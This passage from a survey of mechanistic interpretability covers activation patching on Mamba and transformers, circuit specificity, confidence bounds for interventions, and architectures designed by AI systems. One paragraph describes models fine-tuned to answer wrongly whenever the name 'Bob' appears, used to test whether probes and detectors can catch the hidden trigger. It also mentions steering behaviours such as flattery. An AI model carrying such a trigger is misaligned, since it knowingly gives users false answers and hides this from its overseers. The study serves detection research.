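Silencing the first set affected more than loss. On a test of finding a fact hidden in 1,024 tokens of text, it cut the success rate from 30 out of 30 to zero in both the Mamba-2 model and an older Mamba with 2.8 billion parameters. Silencing a random set of equal size left both at 30 out of 30. A stricter control silenced other units whose step sizes were equally active. This did not hurt Mamba-2's performance, but it also reduced the older model's score to zero, so in that model the effect was not specific to the first set, although the random control had suggested it was.

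On the boundary predictions, a single search was more reliable in the older Mamba, which has a separate step size for every channel, and in four Pythia transformers. Jiang and Zhang suspect that localisation becomes ambiguous when a model shares one gate among many computations. Their controls are consistent with this but don't rule out other differences between the models. As a check that takes little work, they recommend running a second search of a different kind, then ablating the heads that only one of the searches found.

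#### Circuits that serve every task

A circuit can also pass a comparison with random components without being specific to its task. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, identified circuits for six tasks in five transformers, using 1,000 examples to find each circuit and 200 others to test it. When the circuits consisted of attention heads and MLPs, removing one usually hurt the task more than removing random components of the same types, but removing the circuit for a different task hurt almost as much. Removing a task's own circuit lowered accuracy by an average of 0.7 points more than removing another task's circuit under one search method, and 5.4 points more under a second.

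The circuits overlapped heavily because they shared many MLPs, which the models seem to need for every task. In Llama-3.2-3B, 14 of the 17 components that appeared in all six tasks' circuits were MLPs. Circuits made of individual neurons were much more specific, with gaps of 27 to 29 points, but they varied from one example to the next. Neurons that recurred in at least half of a task's examples made up a median of 4% of each example's circuit, compared with 89% for heads and MLPs.

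The circuits found depended more on the search method than on the task. On heads and MLPs, the two methods' circuits for the same task had a Jaccard overlap (the share of components in either circuit that appear in both) of 0.23, while one method's circuits for two different tasks had an overlap of 0.56. Both methods estimate the effects of patches instead of running them, so estimation errors may explain some of the disagreement.

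### What statistical guarantees can cover

Researchers often run interventions until the score looks stable, or scan many components and report the best one. Both practices can turn luck into a finding. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, adds confidence intervals that allow for them. The researcher first declares which inputs and which interventions the claim covers, and the score must lie between 0 and 1. If the number of interventions n is fixed in advance, the true average lies within

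√(ln(2/δ) / 2n)

of the measured one with probability of at least 1 − δ. With 1,000 swaps and δ = 0.05, the margin is 0.043, so a measured IIA of 0.90 supports a true value between about 0.86 and 0.94.

This interval fails if the researcher checks the score as it comes in and stops when it looks good. Asiaee's simplest solution divides the permitted error δ over all possible stopping points, which widens the margin at 1,000 swaps to 0.095. A second method adapts to how much the scores vary and often gives a much smaller margin. On circuits for indirect object identification in GPT-2 small, the margin after 2,000 runs was about 0.070 with the first method and 0.005 with the second. A researcher who scans many candidates also has to divide δ among them, which for the 144 heads of GPT-2 small raises the fixed-sample margin at 1,000 runs from 0.043 to 0.066.

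The guarantee applies only to the interventions the researcher declared. Asiaee compressed a network that recognises handwritten digits and swapped each remaining unit between two images with a fixed probability. The best compressed version matched the original 99% of the time when that probability was 0.1, and 69% when it was 0.5. Reporting only the first number would be accurate but would badly overstate how well the small network matches the large one.

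A narrow interval also does not show that the explanation is right. In the IOI experiment, a circuit of three heads recovered 96% of the clean behaviour and one of 13 heads recovered 97%. The method certified that both recovered at least 90%, though they can't both be the full explanation. It would also certify the diagonal direction in the toy network, whose swaps succeed every time. Asiaee notes that the method addresses how to estimate a quantity from limited data, and that whether the quantity reflects the network's causal structure is a separate problem.

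Similarly, results that hold on held-out inputs of the same kind as the original ones may still change on other kinds of input. When Kousar and Zia excluded the images they had used to compute averages, no effect changed by more than 0.024 points. But when they added noise to the images, ablating the early Mamba blocks caused a loss up to 4.1 points larger than the shuffled control did. On clean images, the two losses had been almost the same.

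### Errors that are harder to notice without earlier results

Researchers can detect some of these errors in any network they can run and modify. They can estimate sampling error from the scores alone, identify unnatural activations by comparing them with natural ones, and build a size-matched control using only the change that the ablation made. But the DeiT-Small results suggest running two kinds of control when nobody knows which channels normally hold large values.

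Dormant pathways are harder to detect. Makelov and colleagues suspected the MLP in layer 8 because Wang and colleagues had mapped the circuit and found that the layer played little part in it. In an unstudied network, a direction that removes 47% of the logit difference would look like a modest discovery. Makelov and colleagues could also calculate which directions were disconnected, because a single fixed matrix reads the MLP's hidden values. In Mamba, the matrix Cₜ that reads the state changes with every token, so a direction with no effect at one token may affect the output at the next. A researcher can still compare swapping a subspace with swapping the whole state, and should be suspicious if the subspace swap has the larger effect.

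Redundancy is even harder to detect, because tests of single parts don't reveal it. Kousar and Zia tried the two obvious groups, all the Mamba blocks and all the attention blocks. Of the 66 possible pairs, nine interacted significantly, and all nine were of one kind. In a network made of identical or unfamiliar blocks, a researcher wouldn't know which ones to remove together, and could conclude from a series of small effects that the network doesn't use the mechanism at all.

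Non-uniqueness doesn't make any test fail, so a researcher has to look for it. Jiang and Zhang could design two searches because they knew what the step size does. Someone without that knowledge could run two general-purpose search methods and ablate the parts on which the methods disagree. Agreement between the methods would be only weak evidence of uniqueness, because both might favour components that the network needs for every task. Comparing circuits for several unrelated tasks would reveal this, but a new architecture may not yet have a set of tasks with well-matched prompts.

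## Does it matter whether an interpretability method is independent of architecture?

Researchers disagree about how much it matters that activation patching can run on almost any network. Some want the field to focus on methods that will carry over to whatever replaces the transformer. Others would rather understand one network thoroughly, whatever its design, or change how developers build networks so that the networks need less explaining.

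### The case for methods that carry over

The usual argument for architecture-independent methods is that the most capable AI systems may turn out not to be transformers. Methods that work only on transformers would then explain weaker systems, but not the ones people most need to understand. Some of that understanding would transfer, but nobody knows how much.

Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of mechanistic interpretability, that even modest changes to the transformer cause problems for interpretability methods. Many current language models replace each MLP with a mixture of experts, a set of smaller MLPs from which a router picks a few for each input. Patching an activation at one such layer can change which experts the routers pick in later layers, so the effect on the output can reflect both the patched information and the different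 choice of experts. A researcher could separate the two by running the patch twice, once with the later routers held to their original choices. Mixtures of experts also enlarge the search for circuits. If a router picks two of eight experts, there are 28 possible pairs at one layer and 784 combinations over two layers, and some models have 256 or more experts per layer.

Independence from architecture may also be a sign that a method is sound. A method defined in terms of attention heads may pick up the way a transformer happens to carry out a computation, while one defined only in terms of variables and interventions has a better chance of finding the algorithm itself. Proponents rightly treat this as weak evidence. The flexible alignment maps that Sutter and colleagues tested are also independent of architecture, and they matched an algorithm to networks with random weights. Testing a network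 only on its inputs and outputs works for every architecture too, but it doesn't examine the internal computation.

### Understanding one network first

Stefan Heimersheim, who wrote the guide to activation patching with Neel Nanda, isn't very worried about methods tied to one architecture. He thinks independence would be nice to have, but that the biggest hurdle is understanding any network that produces advanced language, at the level of GPT-2 or above. Nobody can write an ordinary program that speaks English, let alone reasons, and nobody knows how GPT-2 produces English. Heimersheim expects the first success to be much harder than the next. He doesn't think understanding an image classifier would count as that first success, because image classifiers are much less capable.

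The research on Mamba gives this view some support, since the teams knew to look for induction and name-copying circuits that others had already found in transformers. But induction and name copying are small parts of what a language model does. Nobody has yet understood a whole language model, so we don't know how much easier it would be to understand a second one.

On a less demanding view, it doesn't matter whether anyone can interpret GPT-4 in particular, as long as there is an equally capable model that people can interpret and a good enough case for using it instead. Developers could then use only a well-understood architecture. That case is difficult to make, because a company with a cheaper or more capable design that nobody understands would have to give it up, and so would its competitors. The interpretable model would also have to keep up as other models become more capable.

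### Building interpretability in

If one interpretable model per capability level is enough, developers could design a model to be interpretable. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes an attempt by Guide Labs, a company that builds such models. Its model, Steerling-8B, has 8 billion parameters and a transformer backbone. The team inserted a module between the backbone and the matrix that produces the logits. This module represents concepts as directions and adds up their contributions, and the sum includes another part that covers whatever the labelled concepts miss.

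Because the logits are a linear function of this sum, a researcher can calculate exactly how much each concept contributes. For example, if the direction for "medicine" adds 1.5 to the logit of the word "dose", the direction for "cooking" adds 0.4, and the unlabelled remainder adds 0.6, the logit is 2.5. Removing "medicine" lowers it to 1.0. The researcher doesn't have to search for the site of the intervention, because the designers built it into the model.

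To supply the labels, the team built an annotation system with more than 33,000 concepts and ran it on over a trillion tokens of text. In training runs that spanned a thousandfold range of compute, adding the module caused a small, fixed shift in how performance scaled with compute, rather than a penalty that grew. Steerling-8B came within about 10% of the average benchmark performance of open models of similar size. Those models had used 2 to 16 times as much compute, so this comparison can't isolate the module's effect on performance, and the scaling runs are better evidence of it.

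Because the module comes after the backbone, it can show that an answer drew on the concept "medicine", but not how the backbone arrived at that concept. Researchers would still need methods such as patching for everything upstream. Yang (2026), in *Generative Interpretability via Scalable Neuro-Symbolic Models*, makes a similar objection to this general type of design. A single layer of readable concepts captures only one stage of a computation with many steps, and Yang argues that this isn't enough to trace a bad output to its cause.

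Yang's alternative, generative interpretability, is an architecture in which every output depends on several intermediate values that people can understand. For example, a customer-service model would have to compute an explicit refund amount, which an auditor could inspect and correct before the model acted on it. Yang proposes to build such models by combining neural networks with symbolic systems. An older program of this kind, NLProlog, proves statements in a chain of readable steps and uses text embeddings to judge similarity within each step.

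Yang offers no experiments and acknowledges several obstacles. A general model would need a symbolic vocabulary for every subject, and the Cyc project, which began building one in the 1980s, has paused. Most existing hybrids of this kind follow a fixed workflow for one task. It is also unclear which kinds of knowledge belong in the symbolic part.

Yang also argues that tools applied after training can explain a model but can't change its behaviour systematically. According to Yang, activation patching modifies one type of behaviour at a time and depends on labelled data. That fairly describes most patching experiments, but these limits matter more when patching is used as a safeguard while a model is in use than when it is used to find out how a network works.

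Neither design would help anyone examine a capable system that someone else had built without such features. How much independence matters for those systems depends on two things researchers can measure. One is whether networks with different architectures learn similar algorithms from the same data. Heimersheim's expectation that the second network will be easier depends on this. The other is how long it takes to adapt the tools to a new design. If it takes only a few days, unfamiliar architectures are much less of a concern.

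### Do different architectures learn similar algorithms?

Barez and colleagues distinguish two versions of universality, the claim that networks converge. In the weak version, networks learn the same algorithms but may encode them differently. In the strong version, their internal representations converge too. If the strong version is true, methods and detailed findings should transfer between architectures with little change. If only the weak version is true, a researcher studying a new architecture would have a good idea of which algorithm to test but would have to locate that algorithm's variables again. Causal abstraction suits that situation. Barez and colleagues judge that the weak version has more support and that the similarity scores used to support the strong version are fragile.

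Evidence across architectures is mixed. *Five Architectures, One Shared Space Cross-Model Representational Alignment Without Weight Merging* (2026) compared Mamba with four transformers, using a match rate based on nearest neighbours in their representations. At the final layer, the four pairs that included Mamba matched least of the ten, averaging 0.23 against 0.39 for pairs of transformers on one set of test items. Even the weakest pair scored at least 35 times the level expected by chance. Three-quarters of the way through the networks, the gap between the averages was only 0.014. The representations of three transformers changed substantially, and in a shared direction, on entering the last layer, but Mamba's did not change in this way. A comparison at the final layer alone would therefore overstate how different Mamba is.

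Mohan and colleagues were more pessimistic after comparing circuits in Mamba and transformers. They measured an activation similarity of 0.78 but a functional similarity of only 0.23, and found that just 5% of features could transfer between the architectures. They infer that features that look alike often encode different information. Wang, Ge and colleagues, by contrast, had found closely matching features and the same induction algorithm in small Mamba and Pythia models.

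These results may not conflict. *Revisiting the Relation Between Robustness and Universality* (2025) notes that studies for and against universality differ drastically in what they count as equivalent. *Comparing Latent Concept Formation in State Space Models and Transformers* (2026) points out that the common measures of overall geometry can show that two sets of activations are similar, but not which words or concepts make them similar.

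#### Comparing algorithms without stating them

A more direct test would ask whether two networks run the same algorithm. Usually a researcher would have to work out both algorithms first. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, propose a way around this. They reason that two algorithms are equivalent if any network that implements one also implements the other. Their procedure makes many variants of each network and checks whether the two families can be told apart:

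1. Find the components of each network that don't matter for the task, and make variants by intervening on them. The variants should still run the original algorithm.
2. Draw two variants of the first network and one of the second. Record whether the first variant's activations are at least as close to those of its sibling as to those of the variant from the other network. Closeness here means how well a linear map can turn one set of activations into the other.
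3. Do the same starting from the second network, and repeat both comparisons many times.

If the networks run the same algorithm, siblings should be no closer than strangers, and the sibling should win about half the time. If they run different algorithms, the sibling should nearly always win. The final score, called congruity, is 1 in the first case and 0 in the second. With ten rounds, or 20 comparisons, 11 wins for the sibling would give

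1 − |11/10 − 1| = 0.9

and 18 wins would give 0.2.

Sun and Toneva first checked the method on networks with known algorithms. The networks had to decide whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Sun and Toneva wrote six solutions, four that sort the list and two that count, and generated 100 transformers for each. Congruity was high between networks with the same solution. It averaged 0.43 between different sorting solutions, but only 0.01 between sorting and counting solutions, so the score also reflects how closely two algorithms are related.

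Sun and Toneva next compared GPT-2 and Pythia models of various sizes on indirect object identification. Earlier studies had found that the two families use different circuits, each fairly consistent across sizes. The congruity scores fit this finding, averaging 0.73 and 0.92 within the families and 0.13 between them. They could not fully explain some exceptions, such as a higher score between Pythia-160M and GPT-2 medium.

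This weakens the hope that understanding one language model will explain the next, because both families are transformers and they still solved a simple task differently. But they were trained on different datasets, so the result doesn't show whether they would still differ if trained on the same data.

Pythia and the original Mamba models would make a better comparison, since both were trained on the same dataset, the Pile. Ensign and Garriga-Alonso have already found a circuit for a version of this task in Mamba-370m, and other researchers have mapped one in Pythia. Someone could run the procedure on Mamba-370m and Pythia-410M with the same prompts. Sun and Toneva tested only transformers, though their theory doesn't require transformers.

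The method needs a circuit for each network, so a researcher would still have to find a circuit in the second network, though not interpret it. The method also compares activations through linear maps, so two networks could run the same algorithm and still get a low score if one stores its variables by magnitude, as the small recurrent networks of Csordás and colleagues did. In such a test, a high score would therefore be more informative than a low one.

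### How long does it take to adapt the tools?

The best early evidence on adaptation concerns tools simpler than circuit analysis. Paulo, Marshall and Belrose (2024), in *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?*, tried three of them on Mamba and on RWKV, another modern recurrent design, about four months after Mamba's release.

The first was steering, which adds a vector to the residual stream to make a behaviour more or less likely. The vector is the average activation on answers that display the behaviour minus the average on answers that don't, using multiple-choice questions about behaviours such as flattering the user or refusing a request. Adding it to Mamba-2.8b changed the probability of a behaviour by at most 0.15, compared with 0.2 in BTLM-3b, a transformer trained on the same text. Steering barely changed some behaviours, including flattery, in either model. In the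 larger RWKV model, the effects were often smaller than in a Llama transformer but more consistent.

They also computed steering vectors for the recurrent state, which transformers don't have. Changing this state also altered the model's behaviour, but combining this with ordinary steering helped only slightly, probably because a change to the residual stream already changes the state. In one demonstration, a single change to RWKV's state, just before it began to answer, made it tell a story in French about dogs.

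The tuned lens converts the residual stream at each layer into a prediction of the next token, using a linear map plus a constant, both trained separately for each layer. In Mamba and RWKV, as in transformers, the predictions improved steadily with depth. The method requires layers that normalise their input and add their output to the stream. Paulo and colleagues note that it is unclear whether the method suits networks that normalise the stream after the addition, so looped transformers such as Ouro and Huginn might need a different version.

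The last experiment tested whether a probe can find the right answer inside a model that gives the wrong one. The researchers fine-tuned Mamba and the transformer BTLM on eleven tasks to answer wrongly when the prompt contained the name "Bob" and correctly when it contained "Alice". They trained simple probes on easy questions with Alice and tested them on hard questions with Bob. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, a probe based on the difference between average activations scored 0.78 on Mamba and 0.75 on BTLM. Logistic regression scored 0.76 and 0.69. A detector meant to flag the Bob questions by their unusual activations did slightly worse on Mamba than on BTLM, for instance 0.82 against 0.85.

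Paulo and colleagues conclude that these tools largely work "out-of-the-box" on recurrent models, but they did not try circuit-based methods. All three tools mainly read or change the residual stream, which Mamba and RWKV share with transformers, so the experiments give little evidence about whether the tools would work on an architecture without one.

Methods that intervene inside a layer took longer to adapt to Mamba. In 2024, Sharma and colleagues could only approximate attention knockout, and Endy and colleagues published their adaptation of it in 2025, more than a year after Mamba came out.

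A delay of that length did little harm with Mamba, because the models were small and researchers had time to study them. It would matter more if a company put a new design into its most capable system and released it within weeks. Even if Heimersheim is right that the second network is easier to understand, the analysis could still come too late. A developer could shorten the delay by publishing both the fast code and a slow version that exposes every intermediate value.

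### Architectures designed by AI systems

AI systems now propose new architectures so quickly that an interpretability method needing a year of work for each one would cover almost none of them. In *Language Modeling by Language Models*, Cheng, Clark and Richardson (2025) describe a system called Genesys that produced 1,162 designs, and they trained models to check 1,062 of them. In *Neural Architecture Discovery via Autonomous Evolution*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025) ran 1,773 experiments on replacements for attention and obtained 105 designs that beat DeltaNet, the recurrent architecture they started from.

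So far, such designs have come with an account of what each part is for. In the system that Xu and colleagues built, a language model writes the motivation for each architecture along with its code. The ideas are also fairly familiar. When the team had a language model classify the origin of each component, it traced 51.7% of the ideas to a knowledge base drawn from published papers. Many of the best designs combine several parallel branches with gates that control how much each contributes. PathGateFusionNet, for example, first separates direct copying from other processing, then divides the rest among short-range, long-range and recurrent branches.

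The most recent example, *Building AI Research Teams for Autonomous Discovery of Linear Attention Architectures* (Liu, An and colleagues, 2026), used 16 agents based on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, each with a profile from a different scientific field. Every proposal had to state what should change, why the change should help, and which experimental outcome would challenge the idea. The best result, Context-First DeltaNet, adds a vector-shaped memory to the matrix-shaped memory of an existing recurrent model. The information read from the matrix depends on the current query, while the vector contributes the same information for every query. With 1.3 billion parameters, the new model beat the original in language modelling, common-sense reasoning and retrieval.

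These accounts are hypotheses, written before training, about what a part will do. A design can score well on benchmarks for reasons other than the stated one. For example, a gate meant for copying could do something else and still raise the score. Human designs have the same problem, and researchers needed interventions to find that Mamba's convolution joins keys to values.

Nobody appears to have published an intervention study of a machine-discovered architecture. Context-First DeltaNet would be a good subject, because its two memories have stated roles that a researcher can test by swapping them, as Afendulev and colleagues did with hybrid models. One context might be a passage about sailing that gives a code as 417, and the other a passage about cooking that gives the code as 902. The researcher would combine the matrix memory from the first context with the vector memory from the second,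 then ask for the code. If the agents' account is right, the model should answer 417, though it might favour cooking words when continuing the text freely. If it answered 902, the vector would be storing something specific enough to retrieve, and the account would be wrong or incomplete.

The experiment would also need matched prompts and an untrained copy of the network as controls. Running the same test on the original model, which has only the matrix, would show how much of the effect comes from the new vector. The agent that wrote the training code could also write a version that exposes both memories at every token.

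A second arm could measure how much the designer's account helps researchers predict a network's behavior. Two groups would study the same trained network, one with the agents' proposal and one with only the code and weights, and both would predict the results of swaps they had not seen. Xu and colleagues have published their 105 architectures, so someone could repeat this on several of them and count how often the stated purpose of a part matches what it does after training. For PathGateFusionNet, the prediction is that on a pure copying task, restoring the output of the direct-copying branch in a corrupted run should bring back the correct answer, and restoring the outputs of the other branches should not.
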